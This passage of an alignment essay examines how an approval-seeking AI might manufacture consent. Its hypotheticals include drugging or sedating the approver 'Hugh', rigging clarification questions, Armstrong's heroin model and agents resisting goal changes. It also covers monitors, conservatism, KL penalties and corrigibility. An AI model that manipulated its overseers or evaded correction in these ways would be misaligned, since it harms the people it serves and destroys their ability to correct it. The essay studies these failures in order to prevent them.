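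This is a good reason to think a monitor could catch a system whose concepts conflict, but it is less convincing for a system with no internal conflict. If every judge had learned from the same ordinary ratings, they might all approve of the drug, just as the bird classifier was sure about the water bird in the field. Novelty is also an unreliable sign, because a plan to drug someone may resemble a language model's training data, while many harmless plans will be new.

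A monitor could also miss that Hugh's business partner has secretly rewired him, because the system did not plan the operation and receives only an ordinary request to transfer Hugh's savings. Even a system that treats approval as ambiguous after rewiring would first have to detect that somebody had rewired Hugh.

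## Choosing a reading or holding back

A system that has noticed it is unclear whether Hugh's yes counts as approval when he is drugged must still choose how to act. Without asking anyone, it can work out for itself how the concept of approval should extend to this case, or it can avoid every action whose merit depends on the answer.

### How people redefined death

Armstrong's advice on extending a concept such as happiness comes down to four steps:

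1. Keep as much of the old meaning as the new situation allows.
2. Ask why people cared about the feature that used to define the concept.
3. Apply people's preferences about how to extend their preferences, such as a liking for consistency, simplicity or respect for the individual.
4. If several extensions survive, act on a cautious mixture of them.

Franklin and colleagues point out that parliaments do something similar whenever a new situation makes an old legal term unclear. Their example, the redefinition of death, shows how the steps work. When surgeons stop a patient's heart for an operation, the patient has almost nothing else in common with the dead. People had cared about whether someone was gone for good, and this patient isn't. The first two steps therefore both imply that the patient is alive.

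Ventilators produced the opposite case, in which a person's heart still beats but their brain has permanently stopped working. The same reason supports calling this person dead. A committee at Harvard Medical School proposed criteria based on the brain in 1968, and many countries adopted some version of them. But people differed in whether they wanted to extend the concept this way. New Jersey exempts those whose religion rejects brain death, so a patient can be legally alive there and dead in a neighbouring state. Franklin and colleagues expect the definition to change again if doctors learn to repair brains.

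The precedent is encouraging because people extended an important concept without disaster, but it is also a warning because they had a practical interest in the answer. One of the Harvard committee's stated reasons was that the old criteria for death could cause controversy over obtaining organs for transplant. A system that wants Hugh's approval has a similar interest when it decides whether a yes he gives while drugged counts.

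### The same steps on a drugged yes

Suppose a drug makes Hugh say yes to everything. The yes may be the only feature of his ordinary approval that remains, so a system that preserves as much of the old meaning as possible would conclude that this isn't approval. That assumes the system counts the features fairly. If it listed his nod, smile, signature and click separately, it would find that most of the signs of approval had survived. The same method would count Hugh's yes as approval if his business partner had secretly rewired him, because Hugh then says yes to the transfer of his savings, understands it, and will say the same tomorrow.

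Asking why approval mattered works better. Developers might collect Hugh's verdicts because he says no to bad plans, which makes his verdicts informative. That reason rules out a drugged yes, which carries no information even if he also nods and signs. But it assumes the developers wanted information. If they wanted a contented customer, drugging Hugh would produce one. If they did want information, rewiring Hugh would make his opinion of anything that benefits his partner nearly worthless, but his opinion of a holiday would be as informative as ever.

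To apply Hugh's preferences about his own preferences, the system must choose whether to consult him sober or drugged. The sober Hugh would presumably want it to ignore whatever he says on the drug, while the drugged Hugh would want it to obey him. Choosing the sober Hugh is a mild assumption if the drug wears off by evening, because he will hold the same view before and after, but a much larger one if he has been rewired for life.

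The order of the steps can also affect the result. In his AXRP interview, Armstrong says a system could extend people's particular values first and then fit these to their general principles, or start from the principles. He doesn't know which would work better. Suppose Hugh holds the principle "I decide for myself", but also thinks a cult member's donations to the cult shouldn't count as free gifts. Starting from the principle favours letting the rewired Hugh transfer his savings, while starting from his view of the donations favours stopping him.

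All of this depends on how somebody describes the case. In 2026, Armstrong gave Claude Fable 5 a disguised version of an old story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. Armstrong's version called the chicken only a "fellow" who was small, pale and a bit stupid. The model noticed the resemblance to the story but still defended the fellow's humanity. Armstrong concedes that the wording was misleading and says this was the point. He thinks language models are good at weighing concepts against each other but can't be relied on to pick the right ones. Similarly, a report that Hugh "has relaxed and now supports the plan" could be true and still lead a system to the wrong verdict.

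### When a ruling removes somebody's wishes

Redefining a concept is usually harmless, as when astronomers reclassified Pluto, but when a system acts on the concept, changing its boundary changes whom the system serves. Armstrong's example is a person with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new memories. Somebody might reasonably decide that "happiness" is a more useful scientific term if it requires continuous memory, which would exclude this person. An AI system with the goal of increasing happiness would then be free to sacrifice the person's contentment to other goals.

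Ruling that a drugged person's yes isn't approval carries the same risk. Suppose the partner has drugged Hugh, who now asks for a glass of water and begs the system not to lock the door. If the system is motivated only by approval and treats nothing he says in this state as approval or disapproval, it has no reason to bring the water or leave the door open.

The ruling could create a new reason to drug Hugh, because a system that loses points whenever he objects could sedate him so that his objections no longer count. Under Reading B, a yes counts only if it comes from a brain the system hasn't altered. This removes the reward for manufacturing approval but doesn't by itself stop a system from getting rid of disapproval.

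The law on mental capacity avoids this by treating authority and consideration separately. In England and Wales, a patient who lacks capacity can't authorise an operation, but whoever decides must act in the patient's best interests and consider their present wishes and feelings. A system could likewise refuse to treat an altered Hugh's yes as permission while still giving weight to his comfort and objections. That would handle the water and the door, but it wouldn't determine how much weight to give the rewired Hugh's objection to treatment that would restore his old preferences.

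### Scoring by the worst reading

If several readings remain plausible, the most cautious way to combine them is to give each action the lowest score it receives under any of them. This is a form of conservatism, which means choosing only actions acceptable under every plausible reading.

Ordinary help and the drug keep their earlier scores under both reading A, which counts any yes, and reading B. Now suppose a surgical system has a patient who has agreed to an operation under anaesthetic. The operation scores 0.9 under A because the patient will very probably be pleased. It scores 0 under B because the system will have altered the patient's brain before the patient judges the result. Waiting leaves the patient in pain and scores 0.3 under both.

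| Choice | Action | Reading A | Reading B | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh's assistant | Ordinary help | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hugh's assistant | Drug Hugh | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Surgical system | Agreed surgery | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Surgical system | Wait | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The rule protects Hugh, but it leaves the patient waiting in pain. It can't distinguish the two cases because the drug and the surgery both score zero for the same reason.

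Averaging the readings can do better. With weights of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, surgery scores 0.54, which is higher than waiting, while the drug still scores lower than ordinary help. But the average gets both cases right only if the weight on A is between one third and 0.8. Below that range the patient waits, and above it the system drugs Hugh. Armstrong's way of setting the weights doesn't guarantee that they fall within the range.

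A better list of readings would help more than better arithmetic. If the system replaced A and B with the five more serious readings, from recorded signal to agreed change, all five would accept surgery that the patient had judged beforehand, and three would reject the covert drug. A conservative system would then correctly allow the surgery and refuse the drug.

Conservatism would still fail in other cases. The system would have to refuse to sell Hugh's house after an honest argument had changed his mind, because one reading follows his earlier judgement. When the partner has rewired him, each option fails under some reading, since the old Hugh would object to transferring the savings and the new Hugh would object to withholding them. Holding back doesn't avoid the choice, because leaving the money where it is follows the old Hugh's wishes. Somebody also has to decide which readings are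 plausible enough to consider, and that is much of the judgement that conservatism was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Turning the caution down

Byrnes thinks it is tolerable for an AI to be sometimes paralysed by indecision, as long as nobody puts it in charge of an emergency such as an aeroplane fire. It could still invent useful things, including safer successors. He worries more about a system that is paralysed all the time. Its developers would presumably make it less conservative until it did useful work, and it is unclear whether the remaining caution would be enough for safety.

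A small extension of the example shows how this could happen. Let c be a caution setting between 0 and 1, and score each action as follows:

score = (1 − c) × average over the readings + c × worst score

If A has a weight of 0.9 and B a weight of 0.1, the surgical patient waits at full caution. The system operates once the caution setting, c, falls below 0.63, and it would drug Hugh only if c fell below 0.11, so it handles both cases correctly at 0.5. Then the hospital asks for a minor procedure that scores 0.35 under A and 0 under B, barely better than waiting. The system won't perform it until c is below about 0.05, where it would also drug Hugh. Developers who watched only the hospital would see an improvement each time they lowered c.

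The numbers are invented, and developers could use different settings for different kinds of action, but they would then need to know in advance which kinds are dangerous. Armstrong proposes starting with deliberately excessive caution, such as using a smoothed version of the worst score, and replacing it as the system learns how easily a small error in specifying human values can ruin an outcome. He also warns that a system that copied people's level of caution would probably not be cautious enough.

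### Narrow concepts and familiar methods

Caution can also apply to the concept itself. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives the example of a category known to include the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. The simplest category that fits is "odd numbers", which also includes −1 and numbers of any size. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" is more conservative still. The narrowest option is "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", which would never include anything new.

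Jessica Taylor and three co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrate the same trade-off with a system that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 examples. If its concept is too simple, it may make extremely tiny ones because they are cheap. If its concept is too narrow, it can't make any, since no new screwdriver exactly matches an old one. They suggest accepting only unambiguously positive cases, but say it isn't clear that there is a natural stopping point between these extremes.

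A narrow concept of approval has an advantage over forbidding drugs, electrodes and surgery one at a time. The approver's brain is unaltered in every ordinary example, so a narrow enough concept would require an unaltered brain, even if nobody had thought of the methods this rules out. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) describes the strict version, in which a learner that must avoid every false positive adopts the smallest concept consistent with its examples. The paper also considers cases that can change in order to be accepted, where a false positive does harm only if something moves into it. Counting a drugged yes as approval would therefore be harmless if nobody ever drugged Hugh, but a system that searches for ways to get a yes is likely to drug him.

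Conservatism about methods would restrict the search by making the planner prefer plans that resemble those people already use or approve of. In Arbital's example, a system with the goal of producing smiles on real, happy people wouldn't invent a new drug, but it might hand out heroin. Hugh's assistant might likewise rule out electrodes but pour him several glasses of wine before presenting the plan, since people have long used drink to make one another agreeable. Arbital also warns that a powerful search will look for loopholes in whatever definition of "conservative" the designers choose.

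### Agents that assume the worst

Mathematical work on pessimistic agents gives caution a more exact form. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an idealised agent that keeps a weighted list of models of the world, each predicting what rewards will follow from its actions. At every step it does the following:

1. Take the models in order of weight until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total, for instance 95%.
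2. Find the plan whose expected reward is highest under the least favourable of those models.
3. Hand the decision to a trusted mentor if that reward is zero, or if the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better.

The proof that this agent is safe relies on a weakness of the training examples, which can't show what would follow an event that has never happened, such as the agent drugging its approver. For any such event, one model on the list matches the true world exactly until the event happens, then predicts a reward of zero forever. No experience before the event can count against this model. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the model, so it expects no reward after causing the event and either does something else or defers. With high probability, it never causes the event for the first time on its own initiative. Designers don't need to describe the event, or even know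 about it.

Whether the agent drugs Hugh can depend on β. If the same rule applied to readings of approval, with weights of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, an agent with β at 0.95 would consider both readings and reject the drug, while an agent with β at 0.85 would consider only A and drug Hugh.

Unlike the simple worst-score rule, this agent doesn't stay paralysed. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run it does at least as well as its mentor while consulting the mentor less and less. A first operation under anaesthetic could therefore go ahead if the mentor chose it. But the proof assumes that the true model of the world is on the list, and the full agent is intractable to compute except in very simple settings. The guarantee also doesn't cover what the mentor does. If Hugh is the mentor and his partner has rewired him, the agent defers to the rewired Hugh.

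Developers of language models already use a more practical form of caution. While rewarding a model for good answers, they penalise it for departing from a base model trained to predict human text. The usual penalty, the KL divergence, is large when the new model often does things to which the base model assigns very low probability. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show why this penalty can fail in new situations, even if the base model is an ideal predictor.

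Suppose that a human assistant would never drug Hugh. A model trained to imitate the assistant only on ordinary days might still assign a probability of 1 in 1,000 to drugging him on a very unusual day. An agent that then drugs him with certainty incurs a penalty of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, relative to the model. The penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the real assistant. If the agent's lifetime penalty limit is more than 10 bits, it can behave perfectly until such a day and then drug Hugh without exceeding the limit.

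Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal imitator, the penalty for switching to a nearly reward-maximising policy stays small whenever something simple happens for the first time. More training data raises the penalty only extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. When they trained a real language model with this kind of penalty, it exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, which changes the rule to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". They couldn't test this imitator because it is also intractable.

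### Whether a system can extend approval well

Caution delays the problem, but a system must eventually extend its concepts to be useful in a changed world. Armstrong believes that it can. He told AXRP that no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail. He has built simple models in which it works, and others in which there are too many options and the wrong choice does too much damage. He considers the question mostly an experimental one.

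Byrnes is less hopeful, because an extended concept has no obvious ground truth. Surgeons could show that a patient with a stopped heart was alive by waking the patient up, but no similar test shows whether the rewired Hugh's approval is real. Armstrong has come to make much the same point, writing in 2026 that scientists can check a concept against the world and drop it if it fails, as biologists dropped vitalism, the belief in a life force. Nobody can check a value that way, and an AI shouldn't drop "suffering" because the word no longer helps it predict anything. So the two mainly disagree about how well a system could do without a ground truth. Armstrong's optimism is reasonable for the covert drug, where a system only has to reach a verdict that nearly everyone shares. It has much less support in the rewired case, where people disagree.

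Learning theory doesn't remove the difficulty. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends a standard framework for estimating how many examples a learner needs before it will probably do well on new ones. The extended version is for estimating how many requirements a learner must meet before it does well on requirements nobody showed it. Its guarantees depend on assumptions that connect the requirements the learner has seen with those it hasn't. Applying them to Hugh requires assuming that a system which has learned not to flatter or deceive him has thereby learned enough about not drugging him.

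Soares raises a different objection. He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations much more easily than its goals. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he criticises concept extrapolation, among other plans, for not dealing with this. Armstrong replies that a gain in ability is largely a change in the system's model of the world, so if the system revises its goals whenever that model changes, its goals should keep up with its abilities.

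The reply covers when a system should revise its goals, but not how it would know that it had revised them correctly. A system can discover mistakes about facts by observing what happens. For example, it will learn that it got the dose wrong when Hugh falls asleep. But if it wrongly decides that a drugged yes is approval, asking Hugh won't reveal the mistake, because he will be drugged and will agree.

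## Asking the approver instead of guessing

The system could ask Hugh while he is still sober whether approval he gives when drugged would count, since asking him once he is drugged is useless. Christiano expected consulting Hugh to prevent deep misunderstandings, because Hugh can rate the action "consult Hugh" highly. Armstrong also recommends asking people for advice, ideally about how to choose between interpretations that are all plausible but hard to satisfy together.

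### What an answer is worth

Reading A counts any yes from Hugh, while reading B counts only a yes from a brain the system hasn't altered. As before, ordinary help scores 0.8 under both readings, while drugging Hugh scores 1.0 under A and 0 under B. With weights of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on B, a system that acts without asking gives ordinary help, and its expected score is 0.8.

Now suppose the system can ask Hugh which reading is right, and he will answer truthfully. It expects him to say "A" with probability 0.6. It will drug him and score 1.0 if he says "A", or help him and score 0.8 if he says "B". Its expected score from asking is 0.92, as in the splintering calculation.

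The answer is therefore worth 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12, which decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information. When the weights add up to 1, Armstrong's measure of splintering always equals this value, because both are the average loss from acting before the system knows which reading is right. This value is also the most the system should give up for a truthful answer. If asking would lose 0.05 in time and annoyance, the system asks, and the sober Hugh presumably says "B".

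With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the system would drug Hugh if it couldn't ask, and an answer raises its expected score by only 0.98 − 0.90 = 0.08. If asking lowers the score by 0.1, the system drugs him without asking. The calculation goes wrong because it uses the system's own weights. An observer who knew that the developers meant B would value the answer at 0.8, because it would replace a plan that scores 0 with one that scores 0.8.

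Reducing the penalty for asking to 0.01 would help, because the system would then keep asking until its weight on A passed 0.9875. Developers could also borrow from conservatism and have the system ask whenever its preferred plan would be unacceptable under at least one plausible reading, however small the expected gain from asking. It would then ask about the drug whatever its weights, provided B was on its list of readings.

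Hugh may also misunderstand the question. If he answers wrongly one time in ten, the value of asking at weights of 0.6 and 0.4 falls from 0.12 to 0.076. Under those weights, there is then a 4% chance that B is right but Hugh says "A" by mistake, and the system drugs him, apparently with his permission.

### Whether language models ask

Language models often don't ask for clarification even when asking would take almost no effort. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) compared how models judge a question with how they respond to it. The models recognised that many questions were ambiguous, but when simply given the same questions, they rarely asked what the user meant. Giving them relevant documents made their answers more accurate but also made them less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous. If that carries over to Hugh's assistant, giving it a detailed record of his past preferences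 could make it less likely to check with him.

Telling a model to ask doesn't fix this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method gives one reward for asking only when the query is ambiguous, and another when the user's reply makes the correct answer more likely. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly scores a question by how far the reply moves the model's beliefs towards the user's true goal. Both methods require somebody who already knows the right answer. Developers know the right answer for the covert drug, so they could train a model to ask about that, but they don't know it for a Hugh whom somebody else has rewired.

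*AgentAbstain* (2026) surveys earlier tests and reports that agents that use tools also tend to invent details they need but don't have. One of those tests found that ten language models asked too rarely, and that the problem got worse as conversations went on. *AgentAbstain* itself pairs cases where the agent should hold back with similar cases where it should act, so an agent can't do well by asking every time.

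*Asking What Matters* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence that models can learn to ask about the right things. It describes a model trained to ask about details of a software task that affect the result and that the user can supply. The model matched GPT-5's performance while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise agents' success rate by about 15 percentage points when the goal was underspecified, but would do little to reduce violations of constraints. "Don't drug Hugh" is a constraint on how the system reaches its goal, so an assistant could ask sensible questions about the goal and still drug him.

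Asking less is sometimes reasonable. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that people following instructions about placing blocks seldom ask directly about ambiguous wording, whereas in one example a language model offered both interpretations and asked which was meant. People can often leave an ambiguity alone because their partner will correct them later. A system can also state an assumption and carry on. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes this response in research agents from asking and from showing no sign of noticing the ambiguity. Leaving an ambiguity alone and stating an assumption both depend on a user who can still object, so if the system writes "I am assuming that your yes will still count", Hugh has to read it before he takes the drug.

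In these tests, the user is a reliable source. The simulated user in *LHAW* (2026), for example, can see the full instructions that the agent lacks. The results are therefore evidence about how often a system would seek a truthful answer, but not about what happens when the question or the system has changed the person answering. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaces an agent's task with "xxxx", leaves everything else unchanged, and lets the agent either act or ask. Researchers could adapt this design to study altered approvers by changing a single line to say that somebody had sedated the user.

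### Questions that change the person answering

Every question affects the person who hears it. Soares explains that this matters when a system models its operator's preferences and knows that its actions can change them, because actions that make those preferences easier to satisfy will score well. Asking "Wouldn't you like to stop worrying about all these decisions?" might be such an action, even if the system records it as a request for information.

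Soares also describes how asking someone a question can lead to a wrong answer. Developers may want a system to use only valid arguments when it predicts how people's moral views would develop, so it needs examples of arguments that people have labelled valid or invalid. The natural way to get these labels is to show people the arguments. In everyday life this works fairly well, because an argument that persuades clever, sceptical people is often valid. But a powerful search could find an invalid argument for taking the drug that persuades nearly everyone. If it persuaded Hugh, he would label it valid, and the system would store his mistake as training data. This could happen without anyone tampering with his brain, and asking more people wouldn't help if the argument persuaded them too.

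A system can use a drug to get the answer it wants from the approver. In Armstrong's *Heroin model*, an AI can force heroin on a person or leave them alone. The AI assumes that people act rationally on preferences it can't change. At first it believes that heroin is bad for the person, so it doesn't force it on them. Then it learns that people who have had heroin desperately seek more, while others moderately avoid it. If people are perfectly rational, the only preference that fits is "I strongly want heroin if you force it on me, and mildly want to avoid it if you don't." The AI can satisfy the strong want more fully than the mild one, so it forces heroin on the person. Learning more about people has made it behave worse, and no behaviour could refute its assumption that they are rational, because it can always explain what they do with a more complicated preference.

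In the discussion that followed, Armstrong added that once the person is addicted, the AI can ask whether some goal is their true one and promise heroin for a yes. The person will then say yes to any goal the AI names.

One participant objected that the AI's conclusion doesn't follow. The person never chose whether the AI would force the heroin on them, so their behaviour can't show how they rank life with the injection against life without it. If everything after the injection were worth 1,000 less, the person would act in exactly the same way, but forcing the heroin would be a terrible plan. Desperate searching might show that having heroin is wonderful, or that being without it is unbearable. Armstrong agreed that the AI would need some way of putting the two situations on a common scale. The objection is a good one, and it narrows the model's lesson. An AI like this would not necessarily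 drug anyone, but watching or questioning an addict can't establish whether it should have.

### Choosing the answer by choosing the question

A system can bias the answer without drugging anybody, by choosing which question to ask. Suppose it could ask Hugh either "Should I take you at your word?" or "Should I ignore you if I have tampered with your brain?" Both sound fair, and Hugh would say yes to either, but a yes to the first supports reading A and a yes to the second supports reading B. Armstrong warns that a system that can predict the reply to each question is close to choosing its own goal and having people approve it.

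In the running example, a system that asks a question guaranteed to get the answer "A" can then drug Hugh and score 1.0 by A's standard. An honest question has an expected score of 0.92, and a question guaranteed to get "B" leads to a score of 0.8. A system that judges each plan by the reading it will hold afterwards therefore asks the question that guarantees "A".

If the system instead judges the rigged question by its present weights, drugging Hugh is worth only 0.6, because there is a 0.4 chance that B is right. The system then has no reason to rig the question. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah makes a similar point in an exchange that Armstrong takes up in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*. If there is a true goal and the agent reasons correctly about what it might be, the agent can't expect new evidence to push its beliefs in a direction it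 has chosen, so rigging the evidence would never be the best policy.

Armstrong replies that this holds only if the agent can't influence what it is learning about. A rule such as "start at 50–50, then believe what the programmer says" looks like ordinary learning from evidence, but the agent can affect what the programmer says. Shah is right about a system that understands how its own wording produced Hugh's reply, since it would treat a yes to a loaded question as uninformative. But the designers have to build in that understanding. If they instead build in the assumption that Hugh's answers are always sincere and correct, the system will believe his yes even when the question was loaded.

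Rewarding the system for asking isn't enough either. Suppose the designers make asking Hugh about the drug always score 2 more than giving it to him. If the system drugs him, his bliss leads it to score the drug at 5 and asking at 7. If it asks, the sober Hugh's horror leads it to score the drug at −10 and asking at −8. Drugging him therefore scores 5 and asking scores −8, so the system drugs him.

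Armstrong suggests teaching the system which questions are manipulative. People would label a set of questions and answers, and the system would prefer questions that resembled the honest ones. It could also propose new examples for people to label, provided it did so without manipulating them. He expects this to work only for a time. A capable enough system could find questions that resembled the honest ones but still got any answer it liked, and it could also influence how people labelled the examples. He thinks people could then teach it nothing, because it would know that it could have got them to teach it the opposite. It would have to extend its concepts by its own judgement, with some extra caution.

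### Learning that a system can't push

Armstrong and colleagues give a precise condition for a learning process that an agent can't push in this way. They call a process unriggable if the goal it will lead to, averaged over everything the agent might observe, is the same whatever the agent does. With two readings and a choice of questions, the condition is that

P(A) = Σ P(answer | question) × P(A | answer), summed over possible answers

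has the same value for every question. An honest question gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. A question that always produces the answer "A" gives 1, so a process that accepts both questions is riggable.

A career example from Armstrong and colleagues shows how badly a riggable agent can behave. Suppose the child, for whom banking is worth 10 and medicine 1, is certain that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It adopts whichever goal it hears, so it chooses its career by choosing whom to ask. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, asking her is worse by the standard of either goal, but the child still does it, since 10 − 1 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that whenever a process is riggable, some relabelling of its goals would make the agent accept a certain loss of reward, as the child does here. In their grid version, the child walks all the way to its mother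 to hear an answer it already knows, and scores 9.5 when it could have scored 9.9.

An unriggable process can still go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that if it plays white, its goal is for black to win, and vice versa. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals.

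They therefore prefer the stronger condition of uninfluenceable learning, in which the goal depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not change. In *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, Armstrong adds that a process that meets only the weaker condition is fragile. If the child thinks that "mother says banker, father says doctor" is exactly as likely as the reverse, which parent it asks makes no difference on average. Finding one parent's diary would probably make one of those possibilities more likely than the other. But if the parents have agreed on an answer in advance, the diary changes what the child expects from both of them equally.

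Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by choosing a standard procedure and defining the right answer as the one that procedure would have produced. For Hugh, the right answer might be the reply he would have given to a fixed question, asked by a particular person on a particular morning. The system could still talk to him at other times, but only to work out what that reply would have been. In the grid, when all four combinations of parental answers were equally likely, the ordinary agent asked its father because he was nearer. It rated this plan at 5.2, but the plan was worth only 2.45 if the mother's answer was the correct one. The agent with a standard procedure made the longer trip to its mother and scored 5.0.

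Having to settle the procedure beforehand makes asking much less appealing, because developers usually want a system to ask about the things they haven't foreseen.

The condition also protects only the choice of goal, not the approver. One critic of the paper imagines a system whose permanent goal is for its teacher to smile as much as possible. Nothing the system does can alter that goal, so its learning is uninfluenceable, but it has a strong reason to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. Likewise, if the standard procedure yielded "A", the system would drug Hugh and still satisfy the condition.

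### Asking whom to ask

A standard procedure names somebody to ask, and so does any instruction to "ask the approver". But what the system has learned about asking also comes from ordinary examples. Byrnes wonders what an AI that wants to seek clarification will do if its supervisor is drunk, confused or dead, or if its own question is a leading one. If every approver it has questioned was alive and sober, then, as with readings A and B, its experience fits "ask Hugh" and "ask Hugh when he is fit to answer" equally well.

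The system can't settle whether the drugged Hugh is able to say what counts as approval just by asking, because it would need an answer from somebody whose answers count. If it asks the drugged Hugh, he will say that his answers count. Legal tests of capacity avoid this regress by having an assessor decide whether the patient is fit to answer. Developers could write a similar rule, but then they would be deciding when Hugh's word counts, not Hugh. If Hugh has died, the system must choose between his widow, his written instructions and its own model of him, and ordinary approval labels give no guidance on that choice.

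Byrnes compares two ways of getting an AI to ask. In one, his monitoring program for edge cases would shut the AI down at every alarm and print out its internal activity. The programmers would work out what the AI had been thinking about and assign that idea a value by hand. This doesn't rely on the AI's motives, but Byrnes doubts that people could keep up with the alarms or make sense of the printouts.

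The alternative is an AI that wants to ask. It could work out what Hugh already understands, choose its words carefully, and learn when he minds an interruption, as people do to understand one another. But Byrnes had hoped that asking would protect people from an AI with the wrong motives, and it can't do that if asking depends on those same motives.

### Whether helpfulness corrects itself

Christiano argued in 2017 that small errors in an AI's motives would tend to shrink. He calls an AI corrigible, in a broad sense, if it helps people clarify what they want, avoid unpleasant surprises and stay in effective control. Even a rough idea of what Hugh, its approver, prefers would include his preference for an AI that shares his preferences exactly, so a corrigible AI would help him build one. Any AI that started close enough to the target would then end up closer. Christiano calls this range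 of starting points a "broad basin of attraction".

A reader compared the problem to a space probe that people can reach only by radio. If the probe reprograms itself whenever it receives the right signal, engineers can correct almost any fault from the ground. But if they accidentally send instructions that stop it from receiving signals, they can never correct anything again. A system that counts a drugged yes as approval has a similar fault, because if it acts on its mistake, the person it drugs can no longer point the mistake out.

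Byrnes, who leans pessimistic but is unsure, thinks a desire to be helpful has several weak points, including the AI's understanding of what it means for a person to want something, its understanding of how people communicate, and its inclination to monitor itself. If its idea of "what Hugh wants" drifts, it will use the drifted idea to decide whether it needs correcting. Byrnes would be convinced that corrigibility is a basin of attraction if developers could measure it perfectly and discourage every lapse, but they can't measure the motive behind an action that well.

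Yudkowsky's objection goes further. He expects powerful AIs to care about consequences, and an agent that cares only about bringing about a particular future has a reason to stop people from changing its goal. It would ask Hugh a question only if the answer was unlikely to interfere with that goal. Byrnes doesn't accept this either. He thinks an AI could care about both outcomes and remaining under human control, and could still care about both after reflection. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares should have admitted in their book that their confidence comes partly from technical intuitions they formed during their research. This is plausibly why outsiders find the objection so hard to assess.

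The researcher Wei Dai took Christiano's definition of corrigibility to require a nearly human ability to model the user and detect ambiguity. Dai argued that an AI without that ability would either refuse most requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano answered that he meant an AI that helps to the best of its abilities, with no minimum level of ability required.

Another participant thought that an AI must at least recognise which actions are important enough to check with somebody. He thought that learning this from examples would require the AI to see the world much as that person does, and compared the risk to founders handing their company to a chief executive with different taste. Christiano disagreed that failing to recognise an important action would make the AI incorrigible. He thought an AI that overlooks a moral problem is still trying to do what people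 want, unlike one that secretly plots to kill everyone.

That distinction is useful because an honest mistake usually leaves room for correction, but it doesn't help Hugh much. A system that sincerely believes a drugged yes counts is mistaken, not treacherous. But once it has acted on that belief, Hugh will never correct it, however willing it is to accept corrections. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Dai asks how anyone could find out whether a basin exists, and how sure developers should be before they rely on it. A reader replied that it might be wide in some directions and very narrow in others. Errors that leave the approver able to complain, such as clumsy flattery, probably lie in a wide direction, and errors about the state of the approver's brain in a narrow one.

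In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Jeremy Gillen argues that the basin is a metaphor for the ordinary engineering process of testing a design, finding its faults and fixing them. Experiments have not yet settled the question. Max Harms told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in October 2025 that his proposal to make corrigibility an AI's only goal had led to essentially no empirical work.

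### Before the drug, several people, or in writing

If developers can't rely on the system to correct itself, they have to decide whom it should ask and when. The table compares three policies in three cases: the system is considering drugging Hugh, his business partner has already rewired him, and he has freely changed his mind.

| Policy | System is considering the drug | Partner has already rewired Hugh | Hugh has freely changed his mind |
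|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Hugh before any alteration | He refuses | Too late to ask | Works, if the system asks again |
| Ask several people | They refuse | They may notice the change in him | They may overrule him |
| Use an answer fixed in advance | It forbids the drug, if it covers the case | It still applies | It overrules him |

Asking Hugh beforehand is the simplest policy, and it works well in the case where the system would otherwise drug him covertly. The system must describe its plan honestly. It must also recognize that it needs to ask before drugging him, which an overconfident system fails to do.

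Asking several people makes manipulation harder. Hugh's friends, for example, might notice that he has suddenly begun to adore his partner. One of Christiano's readers proposed that an outside observer should have to approve any change of overseer, but conceded that a capable manipulator would find it only slightly harder to win over several people than one. The system also must not choose whom to ask, or it could do what the child did with its parents and ask Hugh's brother because his sister would object. Developers could prevent this by naming the people in advance and requiring the system to ask all of them.

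An answer fixed in advance is the closest of the three to uninfluenceable learning, and the only one that the partner's operation can't affect. But it has the same weakness as the document Margo signed before her dementia. The person who gave the answer may not have foreseen the situation, or may have since changed their mind.

The policies work better together. While sober, Hugh could write down what should happen if somebody alters his brain, and name who should then speak for him. This would cover the drug, and also the rewiring if he wrote it early enough. He would need to be able to revise the document, because people change their minds, but then a rewired Hugh could also revise it at his partner's suggestion. Delaying every revision by a week would protect against a drug that wears off by evening, but not against rewiring, because the rewired Hugh could still approve the change a week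 later.
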